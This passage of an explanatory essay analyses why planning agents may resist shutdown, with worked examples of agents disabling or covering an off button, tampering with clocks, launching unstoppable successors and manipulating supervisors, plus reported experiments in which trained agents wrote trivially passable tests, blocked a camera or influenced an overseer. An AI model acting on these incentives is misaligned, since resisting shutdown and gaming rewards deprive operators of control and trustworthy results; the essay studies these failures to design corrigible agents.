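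A series of short plans can also keep a button disabled indefinitely, even if no single plan includes doing so. Suppose the 20-step agent must give up at least 5 units to disable the button permanently, but only 1 to cover it for 20 steps. Covering the button saves 1.8, so the agent does it. Ten steps later, it doesn't plan to renew the cover, because renewal would protect only the last 10 steps of its window and save 0.44. When the cover expires, however, the agent again has a full 20 steps to protect, so it covers the button again. After 1,000 steps, the operator has never had a working button, and the agent has given up 50 units, ten times what it would have given up to disable the button permanently.

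A terminal constraint that allowed only plans ending with the button working would help only partly here. The agent could never disable the button for good, but it could still cover it temporarily, because each cover expires by the end of the plan.

In an example from control engineering, Rawlings and colleagues take a system that settles down on its own and make it unstable by adding a controller with a 5-step planning window. The controller picks the best plan for every window, but the system's deviation from its target grows by about 31% per step, or roughly 200-fold in 20 steps. The controller can hold the measured output close to the target for a while by using larger and larger inputs, and the penalty for doing so is still small after 5 steps. With a 7-step window the deviation shrinks by about 1% per step, and with an unlimited horizon by about a third. The example shows that a controller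 can be optimal over each window and unstable over many, but because they chose the numbers to provoke this failure, it doesn't show how often short windows cause trouble.

Delayed damage raises a similar problem. In the earlier example of a shortcut that causes serious damage 20 steps later, the deadline agent takes the shortcut only in its last 20 steps, but an agent with a rolling 20-step window takes it every time because the damage always falls one step outside the window.

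A window of at least 21 steps prevents this. In the button example, a window of at most 33 steps keeps the agent from disabling the button, so any length from 21 to 33 avoids both problems. If the damage takes 40 steps to appear, the window must be at least 41 steps, and no length avoids both. The designer could keep the short window and add a terminal value that covers only later damage. If the terminal value also covers the agent's later rewards, the agent again has more to lose from being interrupted.

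Hutter observes that however long the window is, some task needs a longer one. Five steps, for example, are enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Lattimore and Hutter show that, in the worst case, a short window leads an agent to postpone its reward forever. A designer whose agent performs badly therefore has a reason to lengthen the window, and may not notice when it becomes long enough to make resisting interruption worthwhile for the agent.

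### One-step windows with human foresight

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to get long-term behaviour from the shortest possible horizon. The method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains an agent to maximise only the reward for its next action. That reward includes an approval score, which an overseer bases on how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The foresight comes from the overseer's prediction, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning it comes from the rewards the agent later receives.

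In the button example, a one-step window gives G(1) = 0. The agent has already collected the only reward it counts by the time the operator can press the button, so it would give up no reward to remove the standing risk. An approval score works like a terminal value, except that an overseer who wants the button to work can give a low score to disabling it, even if doing so would let the agent earn more later.

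Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several steps that together earn a high reward in a way its designers did not want. They prove that when a MONA agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to control the current state, reward and approval, but not later states or rewards. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent has an incentive to control all of them.

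The MONA paper tested its method in three environments. In one, agents based on the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agents learned to write tests trivially easy to pass. Their measured reward rose, but their code did poorly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA agents received less measured reward but wrote better code. In another environment, a small grid, ordinary training produced an agent that blocked a camera and then scored twice, while the MONA agent scored once, as intended. Blocking the camera resembles disabling the button, since the agent interferes with oversight first and benefits later. These were small environments built to bring out the problem, and the two that used language models lasted only two steps per episode.

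An agent trained with this method won't discover good strategies that its overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited. It also doesn't prevent single actions that win undeserved approval, such as flattering the overseer, and the agent still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the score. The method doesn't guarantee that a trained model will avoid multi-step hacks either, since the model may have learned such tendencies from something other than the reward.

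The protection also requires the overseer to score an action without observing what it led to. When Farquhar and colleagues let the approval depend on actual outcomes, multi-step reward hacking could return even though the agent was still optimising one step at a time. Outcome-based approval makes the current step's reward reflect later rewards, much as an accurate terminal value does, so the agent again has a reason to protect them.

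## Patience, shutdown avoidance and agents neutral about how long they run

Geometric discounting, like a rolling horizon, gives an agent with steady rewards a constant stake in continuing to run, but a geometric discounter abandons an earlier plan only if it learns something new. How much the agent would give up to avoid interruption depends on its patience, meaning how close the discount factor γ is to one. Several theorems connect patience with shutdown avoidance, and one proposal tries to remove the incentive to avoid shutdown without making the agent impatient.

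### The gain from resisting under geometric discounting

If the agent in the button example disables the button, it collects a reward of 1 at every step without end. The weighted total is 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), which is the agent's stake. If it leaves the button working, each later reward shrinks by a further factor of 1 − p for every step the agent has to survive, and the total is 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)). The gain from resisting is the difference:

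G = 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

The step number doesn't appear in the formula, so the gain is the same at step 10,000 as at step 1. With p = 0.01, the gain takes these values.

| γ | Stake | Expected reward, button working | Gain from resisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 16.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 33.6 | 16.4 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50.3 | 49.7 |

If disabling the button means losing 5 units of reward, the agent with γ = 0.95 will leave it alone, but the one with γ = 0.98 will disable it. The threshold is γ ≈ 0.961. As γ approaches one, the gain from disabling the button grows without limit, while the expected reward with a working button never exceeds 1/p, or 100. So for any finite loss, a sufficiently patient agent will still disable the button.

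An agent with γ = 0.95 has the same stake as an agent with a 20-step window, but it gains 3.2 from resisting, while the window agent gains 1.8. It gains more because geometric weights place part of the total on distant steps, which the agent is less likely to reach while the button works. When p is very small, the geometric agent gains about twice as much as a rolling-horizon agent with the same stake.

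Saklakov derives a similar threshold from a model in which escaping shutdown uses up a step, so the agent loses that step's reward. The most it would give up besides that step's reward is then exactly 1 lower, at 48.75 for γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01. The lost step matters most to impatient agents. With p = 0.01, an agent with γ below about 0.91 wouldn't resist in this model even if it lost only that step's reward. In the button example, where disabling the button takes no time, any agent with γ above zero would disable it if doing so didn't reduce its reward. The model comes from a single-author preprint and illustrates the arithmetic, and its numbers don't describe any real system.

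### Late resistance without a change of plan

Because geometric weights keep the same proportions over time, the agent sticks to its plan, but that plan may be to resist late. Suppose it earns nothing until step 100, when it receives 100. The agent with a 20-step window had no reason to disable the button until the reward entered its window at step 81. An agent with γ = 0.95 counts the reward from step 1, when it is worth only 0.6 units. Its best plan at step 1 is to leave the button alone, then disable it at step 77 if it is still running. Waiting postpones the loss of 5 while the reward is still too distant to be worth much. The agent follows this plan, so someone who could read it at step 1 would have 76 steps of warning.

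The temporary cover shows the same difference. Covering the button for 20 steps reduces reward by 1, and the agent with a 20-step window kept renewing the cover without ever having planned to. With steady rewards, the agent with γ = 0.95 expects a return of 16.8 if it never covers the button, 17.9 if it covers it once, and 18.4 if it renews the cover forever. It therefore plans all the renewals from the start, although it would not give up 5 units of reward to disable the button permanently.

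### How many goals favour avoiding shutdown

The button example assumes that the agent earns reward for running. Several theorems concern how common the incentive to avoid shutdown is across possible goals. Thorstad (2026) explains in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that most of them build on a model by Turner and colleagues (2021), who compare reward functions by rearranging which states receive which rewards.

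Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is shutdown, and each state carries a different reward. The rewards can be assigned to the states in 24 ways. Shutdown has the highest reward in 6 of them, so in the other 18 a patient agent does better to settle in another state. Turner and colleagues prove their result about shutdown for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited run, which corresponds to the limit as γ approaches one. They only conjecture that it holds when γ is close to one. Their result concerns most reward functions, counted as in this example, whereas Saklakov restates it as a claim about almost all of them.

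*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers only goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training, because training doesn't pick goals at random from all possible goals. Several goals may fit equally well. In the game CoinRun, the coin always lay at the end of the level during training, so reaching the coin and reaching the end both fit. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

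Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a new situation, from which it can reach only states it never visited in training. One action shuts it down and yields the shutdown state's reward once. Other actions lead to states the agent can visit repeatedly. No reward is negative. Let V be the expected number of visits to one of these repeatable states, with later visits discounted by γ.

Suppose V is 3, and a goal assigns a reward of 10 to shutdown and 1 to the repeatable state. Shutdown is worth 10 and the alternative 3, so the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, shutdown is worth 1 and the alternative 30, so the agent avoids shutdown. The swapped goal fits the training behaviour just as well, since only the rewards of states the agent never visited have changed. Swapping the rewards doesn't always turn a goal that avoids shutdown into one that chooses it. With 5 for shutdown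 and 4 for the repeatable state, the agent avoids shutdown both before and after the swap.

The argument works whenever V exceeds 1, which depends on how patient the agent is. If the agent reaches the repeatable state on its third step and can then stay there, V is γ²/(1 − γ), and γ has to be above 0.62. If it arrives on its tenth step, γ has to be above 0.82. If it can also return only every tenth step, the threshold is about 0.93. A more patient agent has more states that meet the condition. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, or four fifths when n is 4.

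These thresholds are lower than the 0.961 at which an agent starts giving up 5 to disable the button. The theorem counts every goal for which avoiding shutdown is the better choice, however small the margin. It doesn't measure how much an agent would sacrifice to avoid shutdown, so a high proportion of goals could favor avoiding it even if each gives the agent only a weak incentive to do so.

Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to produce any compatible goal, which lets them turn the proportion of goals into a probability. Thorstad finds this implausible, because it would mean that an agent that had learned not to steal garden snakes had learned nothing about whether to steal an albino one. Trained systems learn general features, such as what theft is, and apply them to cases they haven't met. In the same way, they might learn that they should honour shutdown requests.

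Krakovna and Kramar list this assumption among those they would like later work to relax. The result doesn't require the goals to be exactly equally likely. Suppose training makes each shutdown-accepting goal w times as likely as each of the n goals produced by swapping its rewards. The probability of avoiding shutdown is then at least n/(n + w). With n = 4 and w = 10, this lower bound is about 29%, and w would have to be 396 for it to fall to 1%. Training that generalises well could produce a ratio that high, but the theorem doesn't establish whether it does. A defender might point to CoinRun as a case in which training generalised badly. Thorstad replies that many such examples come from very simple systems, and that broader training makes these errors rarer.

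### What a patient agent will give up

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, connects patience with how much an agent will sacrifice. His result assumes that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes and that its rankings are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. The result doesn't assume geometric discounting or a numerical objective that the agent maximises.

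Thornley illustrates the theorem with an agent whose goal is to discover facts. Suppose it would rather discover 101 facts at step 2 than 50 at step 1. Suppose also that discovering 50 facts and shutting down immediately is no better or worse for it than discovering 50, then none at the next step, and then shutting down. The agent must then prefer discovering nothing at step 1 and 101 facts at step 2 to discovering 50 facts and shutting down. If it can use step 1 to prevent the shutdown, it will give up 50 facts to do so.

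Under geometric discounting, the agent accepts this trade if 101γ > 50, which requires only γ > 0.495. An agent with γ = 0.95 would give up up to 95 facts. The general theorem also covers agents that want to be shut down. For every trade of this kind that an agent accepts, it will give up something either to prevent shutdown or to cause it, and more patient agents will give up more.

An impatient agent can avoid the theorem's conclusion, but Thornley argues that an agent with no patience at all would be almost useless, since it would never accept a loss now for a larger benefit later. The one-step agents in the MONA experiments partly avoid this problem because a human overseer supplies the foresight. For agents that plan for themselves, Thornley asks whether people can make tampering require a larger sacrifice than the agent is willing to make. In the button example, with p = 0.01, the sacrifice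 has to exceed 3.2 when γ is 0.95 and 49.7 when γ is 0.99.

An aversion to tampering learned in training can also act as the cost of resisting. If the aversion is worth 5 units of reward, it works like C = 5, which restrains the agent with γ = 0.95 but not the one with γ = 0.98. Thornley warns that an aversion strong enough in training may be too weak in use, where the agent may find an opportunity to achieve far more. For example, if the reward per step rises from 1 to 10, the gain from resisting for the agent with γ = 0.95 rises from 3.2 to 32, and the aversion no longer restrains it.

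He also doubts that the aversion would cover enough cases. An agent trained not to block the button might still talk its operator out of pressing it, build a decoy button, or make copies of itself that don't respond to the button. Designers could train against each method, but they wouldn't know whether the agent had learned a general rule or a list of forbidden acts.

Thorstad's objections concern how an agent weighs shutdown against its other goals. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent may likewise benefit from avoiding shutdown and still not try to. In terms of the button example, Thorstad expects C to be large for agents with ordinary moral concerns, while Thornley doubts we can verify that.

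In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad also challenges a premise of another theorem by Thornley, which says that an agent will try to stop people pressing the button if it prefers the outcome in which nobody does. The theorem assumes that the agent cares about the results of tampering with the button but not about the tampering itself. That premise fails for an agent that respects people's preferences, which Thorstad compares to a dog that would rather eat something off the ground but drops it when told to. He adds that not always doing what people want is very different from continuing towards a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

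This limits what the theorem implies about catastrophes, but it doesn't address the theorem about patience. An agent that gives some weight to obeying requests will still resist if the gain from resisting exceeds that weight, and patience raises the gain.

### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley's remaining theorem suggests another solution. An agent might have a short run, *s*, or one of two longer runs, earning 1 dollar in the first and 2 in the second. A useful agent prefers the 2-dollar run to the 1-dollar run. If it can rank every pair of outcomes, it can't consider *s* exactly as good as both, so it must prefer one of the longer runs to *s* or *s* to one of them. That preference gives it a reason to influence when shutdown happens.

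In *The Shutdown Problem*, a separate essay on incomplete preferences, Thornley proposes agents that don't rank every pair of options. A person has a preferential gap between careers as an accountant and a clown if they prefer neither, and would still prefer neither if the accountant's salary rose by a dollar. Someone indifferent between two envelopes of cash, by contrast, would choose whichever one received an extra dollar. Thornley wants an agent to have preferential gaps between all trajectories of different lengths, where a trajectory is the agent's whole course of states and actions until shutdown. The agent would still prefer better trajectories to worse ones of the same length. This condition is called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST).

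Thornley defines a preference as a reliable choice, so an agent with no preference between two options sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other. If the agent can guarantee either a short run or a long one, POST allows it to choose the long one half the time. The proposal is meant to keep the agent from resisting shutdown in uncertain situations, where it can only change the odds of each length.

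*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule for these situations, Neutrality+, which Thornley derives from POST and some further conditions. It applies when two options leave the same set of run lengths possible. The agent works out each option's expected utility for each run length, adds these up, and chooses the option with the higher sum. The probability of each length doesn't enter the calculation.

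For example, suppose that an agent receives a reward of 1 per step and the operator will stop it after either 10 or 50 steps. If the agent does nothing, the two lengths are equally likely. At step 1 only, it can give up 5 units of reward to raise the probability of the longer run to 90%. The table compares a neutral agent (one that follows Neutrality+) with agents that maximise expected reward.

| Agent | Value of doing nothing | Value of paying 5 | Choice |
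|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline at step 50 | 30 | 41 | pays |
| Fixed deadline at step 10 | 10 | 5 | does nothing |
| Rolling horizon of 20 steps | 15 | 14 | does nothing |
| Geometric, γ = 0.98 | 20.5 | 24.5 | pays |
| Neutrality+ | 10 + 50 = 60 | 5 + 45 = 50 | does nothing |

Influencing shutdown lowers the neutral agent's reward by 5 at either run length. The agent ignores the better odds of a long run, so nothing makes up for that loss. Even a loss of 0.1 would deter it, whereas the agent with a deadline at step 50 would accept any loss up to 16. Thornley's proposal is therefore much less demanding for the operator, who only has to make sure that influencing shutdown always lowers the agent's reward.

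The agent with a deadline at step 10 also does nothing, but only because it doesn't count rewards after that step. The agent with a 20-step window does nothing at step 1 for a similar reason, but it would accept the same offer at step 4, when its window covers more of the longer run. The neutral agent counts all 50 steps of the longer run. If that run lasted 5,000 steps, the neutral agent would still decline the offer, and it would still give up 2 for a tool that earned an extra 20 late in the run.

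The same long view makes the neutral agent refuse the earlier shortcut that causes serious damage 20 steps later, if at least one possible run is long enough to include the damage.

An agent that ignores the probability of shutdown also won't act to preserve it. Suppose that moving to another computer would earn the agent 10 more units if it runs for a long time, but would make its off switch less reliable. The sum rises from 60 to 70, so the agent moves. It isn't trying to avoid shutdown, but it doesn't count the less reliable switch as a loss.

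### Training agents to be neutral

Cullen and colleagues train agents towards POST with a reward scheme called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent repeats a task many times, and the scheme lowers its reward for run lengths it has already chosen often. The agent can't see or remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between lengths. Its best policy is to choose a length at random and then do as well as possible within that length.

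In each repetition, the agent receives the following reward for collecting a coin of value c:

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k)·(c/m).

The number of the current repetition is i, the number of available run lengths is k, and the number of times the agent has already chosen the current run length is a. The factor λ lies between 0 and 1. Dividing by m, the highest coin value the agent can collect in a run of that length, removes the advantage that longer runs would otherwise have.

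Suppose there are two lengths, λ = 0.9, and the agent has chosen the longer run three times in a row. On the fourth attempt, the scheme multiplies the agent's reward by 0.85 if it chooses the longer run again and by 1.17 if it switches to the shorter one. In earlier work, Thornley and other colleagues proved that any policy that maximises total reward over several repetitions is as neutral and as useful as possible.

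Cullen and colleagues measure neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of run length. With two lengths, the score is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. A split of roughly 79% to 21% scores 0.75. They measure usefulness by the expected share of coin value the agent collects, out of the total available in a run of the length it chose.

The first experiments used small grids, from 3 by 3 to 5 by 5 cells, containing coins and a button that delayed shutdown by some number of steps. The researchers trained agents on 976 grids, using two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 grids with new designs. They compared DReST with a default scheme that rewarded only the value of the coins. They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 written descriptions of similar choices and tested it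 on 1,000 more with higher coin values. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| System | Usefulness, default | Usefulness, DReST | Neutrality, default | Neutrality, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, grids | 0.667 | 0.742 | 0.000 | 0.747 |
| A2C, grids | 0.635 | 0.742 | 0.000 | 0.769 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, written choices | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.966 |

On the test grids, DReST agents were more useful by this measure, although the default agents did better on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random keeps DReST agents from fitting those grids too closely. The default language model chose the longer run in all 1,000 test cases. The DReST model chose it 436 times and the shorter run 564 times, and always took the best coin for the length it had chosen. It needed longer training than the default model to reach full usefulness.

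These tests show that the training can make agents choose at random between run lengths in new but similar situations. They don't show that the agents follow Neutrality+, a question Cullen and colleagues leave to future work. In another test, of 100 written scenarios, the language model could either influence a human overseer, which reduced oversight but brought a higher expected reward, or leave oversight intact, which brought a higher reward for any given run length. The results give some reason for caution, because the DReST model still chose to influence the overseer 47% of the time, compared with 91% for the default model.

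That is a large reduction, but 47% is close to the rate expected from choosing between two options at random. If both options left the same run lengths possible, an agent following Neutrality+ would have left oversight intact every time. The model may have learned to randomise whenever a choice involves run length, without learning to ignore the odds of shutdown when one option costs more than the other.

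Thornley intends POST as a safeguard for agents whose other goals turn out wrong. This makes sense only if POST is easier to instil than good goals, and he suggests it is, because run length is easy to observe and reward accurately. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this by comparing how well POST and other conditions carry over to unfamiliar situations.

### Lost performance

Thorstad objects that a neutral agent gives up too much. In one of the example grids, the agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run, or press a button that delays shutdown and collect a coin worth 4. An agent that always presses the button gets 4. A fully neutral agent presses it half the time and gets 3 on average, yet still receives a perfect usefulness score. If the second coin were worth 400, the neutral agent would still press the button only half the time, and would average 199 less than an agent that always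 pressed it. Thorstad compares this with someone who refuses to pay taxes because, whether or not they go to jail, they will be richer if they don't pay. That person ignores how their choice affects their chance of going to jail, just as the agent ignores how pressing the button affects the length of its run.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. They cite Thornley's argument that, in uncertain environments, an agent following Neutrality+ behaves like one that is certain it can't affect when shutdown occurs. Such an agent still plans well for every possible run length. On this view, it loses usefulness only on tasks that require it to extend its own run, and in many of those an operator who wants it to continue can extend the run instead.

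The size of the loss depends on what counts as shutdown. Suppose the agent in the two-option example is a robot that must give up the 5 units to recharge its battery. If running out of power ends its trajectory, the neutral agent refuses to recharge, for the same reason that it refused to give up 5 units for a longer run. A designer could instead count only the operator's button as shutdown, so that a robot with a flat battery is still on its trajectory but earns nothing. Without recharging, it would then earn 10 whether the operator pressed the button after 10 steps or after 50, for a sum of 20. With recharging, the sum is 5 + 45 = 50, so it recharges. But the robot now also has a reason to protect its power supply from an operator who tries to stop it by unplugging it.

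### Successor agents

A neutral agent might also have a reason to create another agent that isn't neutral, depending on whether its objective counts what happens after its own shutdown. Suppose it can give up 2 units to launch a program that earns 0.8 per step after the agent stops, up to step 50. If those earnings count, a 10-step run is worth 10 − 2 + 32 = 40 and a 50-step run is worth 48. The sum is 88, compared with 60 without the program, so the agent launches it. If the earnings don't count, the sum with the program is 56, so the agent doesn't launch it.

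POST doesn't stop the agent from protecting the program in the first case, because the program's running time isn't the agent's own run length. A designer could define a trajectory as ending when the last successor stops, but the training scheme would then need a reliable way to recognise successors, including copies on other machines. That would weaken Thornley's argument that run length is easy to observe.

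Thornley's definition of a shutdownable agent is narrower than the corrigibility that Soares and colleagues describe. Thornley notes that corrigibility also requires the agent to keep its successors open to shutdown and modification. The DReST experiments did not test this requirement, since none of the grids or written choices let the agent build a successor.

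## When an agent with a deadline has reason to act beyond it

An agent with a fixed deadline seems to have no reason to prepare for the time after it. Rewards after the deadline have zero weight, so running longer earns the agent nothing. Adopting an objective with a later deadline doesn't help either, because the agent judges that change by its present objective.

The argument holds only if the agent judges the future by its present objective and knows when the deadline has passed. It also requires that nothing the agent arranges for after the deadline can bring it reward before then, and that the agent does not expect a further term that its objective also counts.

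### The argument for indifference

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) defines an agent that takes exactly n actions. With no actions left, every state is worth 0 to the agent. With one action left, a state is worth the best expected reward that a single action can bring. With two or more left, it is worth the best expected sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the state that follows. Only the immediate reward therefore matters when the agent chooses its last action, and it is indifferent to whether that action leaves it running, switched off or in control of something like a power station.

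A deadline limits what counts toward the agent's utility, but the agent can still act after it passes. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a paper on agents with limited computing time, therefore treats a deadline mainly as a constraint on the utility function rather than as part of the environment.

Two results are relevant to whether an agent would give itself a longer horizon. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proves that a self-modifying agent will keep its utility function and discount rate if it changes itself only when the change is a strict improvement and the environment can't read or alter its program. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, let the agent break ties in any way. They prove that if the agent foresees the effects of self-modification and judges them by its current utility function,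 it makes only changes that leave it no worse off by that function.

Both proofs use geometric discounting, under which rewards at every future date count. With a deadline, ties between options become common. Suppose an agent with a deadline at step 100 can schedule a new objective for step 101 that counts rewards forever. The change is neither a gain nor a loss under its present objective, so the agent has no reason to make it or refuse it. An agent that requires a strict improvement would keep its objective, but one that breaks ties arbitrarily might make the change. If the change came with a software update that earned 0.1 extra units of reward before step 100, both would accept it.

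Everitt and colleagues define a hedonistic agent, which scores each future step by the objective it will have at that step, not by its present one. It does best to adopt an objective that gives everything the highest score. For the same reason, it would gain by moving its deadline from step 100 to step 1,000. If the highest score is 1 per step, that would raise the total it expects from 100 to 1,000.

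### The shutdown timer

In 2022, the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple proposed a shutdown timer, which gives an agent a reason to stop by its deadline. The agent collects ordinary rewards for its task up to the deadline. At the next step, it receives 0 if it has shut down and a large penalty if it is still running.

Let T be the number of steps before the limit, and let every task reward lie between r_min and r_max. The best and worst possible task totals then differ by at most T·(r_max − r_min). The penalty is a multiple C′ of that difference, with C′ greater than one:

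penalty = C′·T·(r_max − r_min).

If some policy is certain to shut down on time, an optimal agent shuts down on time with probability at least 1 − 1/C′. The proof compares that policy with one that has probability q of still running at the time limit.

1. Even if the second policy earns the highest reward at every step, its expected total is at most T·r_max − q·C′·T·(r_max − r_min).
2. If q is greater than 1/C′, the expected penalty is greater than T·(r_max − r_min), so the expected total is below T·r_min.
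3. A policy that is certain to shut down on time never receives the penalty, so its total is at least T·r_min.
4. A policy with q greater than 1/C′ is therefore worse than one that is certain to shut down, and an optimal agent won't follow it.

Suppose a laundry-folding robot has 10 minutes, or 600 one-second steps, with rewards from 0 to 1 per step and C′ = 100. The penalty for still running after the deadline is 100 × 600 = 60,000. A 1% chance of still running carries an expected penalty of 600, which equals the most the robot could earn by folding, and a 2% chance carries an expected penalty of 1,200. An optimal robot therefore shuts down on time with a probability of at least 99%. The true probability may be much higher, since every extra 0.01 percentage points of risk adds 6 to the expected penalty.

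The range of rewards must include those the agent receives after shutting down. If the robot stops at step 400, the reward for each of the remaining 200 steps must be at least r_min, or step 3 of the proof fails. If the task gave rewards between 1 and 2 per step and a stopped robot received 0, the designer would have to set r_min to 0, which would double the penalty.

No physical switch is perfectly reliable, so certain shutdown is an idealisation. If even the most reliable policy fails to shut the agent down with probability ε, then by the same comparison an optimal agent has at most a 1/C′ + ε chance of still running. With C′ = 100 and ε = 0.1%, the guaranteed minimum probability of shutdown falls from 99% to 98.9%. The difference between optimal and trained agents is a larger problem, because trained agents may only approximate the objective or may have learned goals that extend beyond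 a training episode.

### Resisting shutdown early and seeking it late

Even with the timer, the agent has a reason to resist interruption before its time is up. In the button example, a robot earns 1 per step for 600 steps, with a 1% chance after each step that the operator presses the button. Disabling the button at the start gains the robot about 500 on average, so it would readily give up 5 to do so. The penalty doesn't deter it as long as it can still switch itself off at the end.

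If the button and the robot's own shutdown command share a circuit, permanently disabling that circuit would trigger the penalty of 60,000. The robot would therefore leave the circuit intact, but it could still block the button for most of the run and restore it shortly before the limit.

The time limit restricts how much the agent can usefully do to protect itself. Dalrymple considers a laundry robot that needs 2 of its 10 minutes to secure itself against shutdown. Doing so is worthwhile if the robot would otherwise have more than a 20% chance of losing the whole run. If taking over the world takes at least a day, however, the robot has no reason to begin. Dalrymple describes the timer as a very limited kind of corrigibility because the operator has no control over when it runs out.

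Near the limit, the agent may prefer to be switched off. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) models an agent's death as the end of its observations and actions, and proves that, for an agent that maximises reward, this is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is always 0. An agent that knows its environment therefore avoids certain death if its rewards are non-negative and seeks it if they are negative. Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't normally change what an agent does, but here it can make an agent that avoided death seek it.

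The designer of a timer can make this mistake. Suppose the robot receives −1 for every second that laundry remains unfolded, and 0 once it has finished or stopped. The rewards still span a range of 1, so the penalty is still 60,000 and the proof still holds. But the robot gets the most reward by switching itself off at step 1 without folding anything.

Even with positive task rewards, the penalty can make the expected value of the rest of a run negative. Suppose the robot earns 1 per step and its own off switch has a 0.1% chance of failing permanently, so that its expected loss from the penalty is 60. An operator's press always works and would prevent that loss. With n steps left, continuing is worth n − 60 and a press is worth 0, so the robot would prefer to avoid a press when more than 60 steps remain and would welcome one when fewer remain. With 10 steps left, it would give up as much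 as 50 units of reward to make the operator press the button. It might simply ask, but if asking didn't work, it would have reason to do something alarming to prompt a press.

### True time, clock readings and events

Designers can set a deadline by the true time, by what a clock shows, or by an event such as the completion of the task. The agent can extend the period in which its rewards count unless the deadline is set by the true time. If the robot's rewards count for exactly 600 seconds of true time, slowing its clock gains it no reward and makes it more likely to overrun, so it has a strong reason to keep the clock accurate.

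The incentive reverses if rewards count until the clock reads 600. If the robot halves the clock's speed at the start, it gets 1,200 steps, so it gains 595 even after losing 5 by tampering. Stopping the clock removes the deadline, and a penalty tied to the same clock is never applied.

Hibbard studies the difference between scoring an agent on its observations and scoring it on a model of the world. Ring and Orseau had argued that several kinds of agent scored on their observations would use a "delusion box", which replaces what they observe with whatever they choose. Hibbard instead has the agent learn a model of its environment and scores it on the state of that model.

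In one of Hibbard's examples, the agent scores 1 whenever its previous action matches a variable in the environment that can change every fourth step. An agent that watches the variable is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, so it scores 0.875 on average. If it switches the box on, it loses track of the variable and scores 0.5, so it leaves the box off.

A deadline in true time can work the same way, with the clock used only as evidence of the time. Hibbard demonstrates the approach with two examples but doesn't prove that it works for agents in general. The designer's description of the deadline also has to match true time in the model the agent learns. If it matches the clock's display instead, the agent again has a reason to tamper with the clock.

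When the deadline is an event, whether the agent has a reason to delay it depends on how the agent earns its reward. If a robot earns 1 per step until the laundry is done, it has a reason to leave one sock unfolded. By finishing at step 600 when it could have finished at step 60, it earns 540 more. If it receives its whole reward on completion, it gains nothing by waiting, and a penalty for each step gives it a reason to finish quickly.

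An event that starts or stops rewards can also give the agent a reason to influence people. If rewards stop when a supervisor leaves the room, the agent has reason to keep the supervisor there. If the agent is rewarded when the supervisor declares the work finished, it may gain by getting the supervisor to say so before the work is done.

### Doubt about whether time is up

An agent that reaches a plain deadline may keep going in case its clock is wrong. Suppose the deadline is step 100 and the clock shows step 101, but there is a 1% chance that the clock has run fast and 50 steps remain. If each remaining step is worth one unit, carrying on is worth 0.5 units on average. The agent will carry on if doing so has no downside, and it would give up as much as 0.5 units to avoid being switched off.

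Doubt about the task can have the same effect before the deadline. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, uses the enchanted broomstick from Disney's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice". The broomstick has to fill a cauldron before 1 pm and scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full. Even when the cauldron looks full, there is a small chance that the broomstick's cameras or memory are faulty. Each extra bucket of water slightly raises the probability of success, so the broomstick keeps pouring until it floods the workshop. The entry relies on Cromwell's rule, which warns against giving probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 to claims about the world.

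Arbital's remedy is satisficing, which means accepting any plan that is good enough. A broomstick that accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success can stop once it has carried one out. But this rule still allows plans that flood the workshop or do damage after 1 pm.

Under the shutdown timer, an agent that is unsure of the time stops early. If the laundry robot can earn at most 1 by working another second, it should continue only if that adds less than a 1 in 60,000 chance of overrunning. A robot with an unreliable clock may therefore stop well before the limit.

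A warning signal can recover some of the lost time. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* describes a mail-sorting machine that receives letters at random times and has to route each one before the next arrives. If a signal marks the deadline and the machine can respond immediately, the machine can keep working until the signal comes. Without a signal, it has to weigh the value of a better decision against the risk of being late. The laundry robot would also need a reliable signal, one that left it enough time to shut down.

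### Doubt about whether shutdown worked

A critic of the timer argued that an agent unsure whether its shutdown will work has a reason to keep some control over the world afterwards. The robot with a 0.1% chance of a faulty switch expects to lose 60 to the penalty, so it would give up almost that much to build a guard that checks whether it is off and cuts its power if it isn't. The penalty for outlasting the deadline would therefore lead the robot to build a guard that has to keep working after the deadline.

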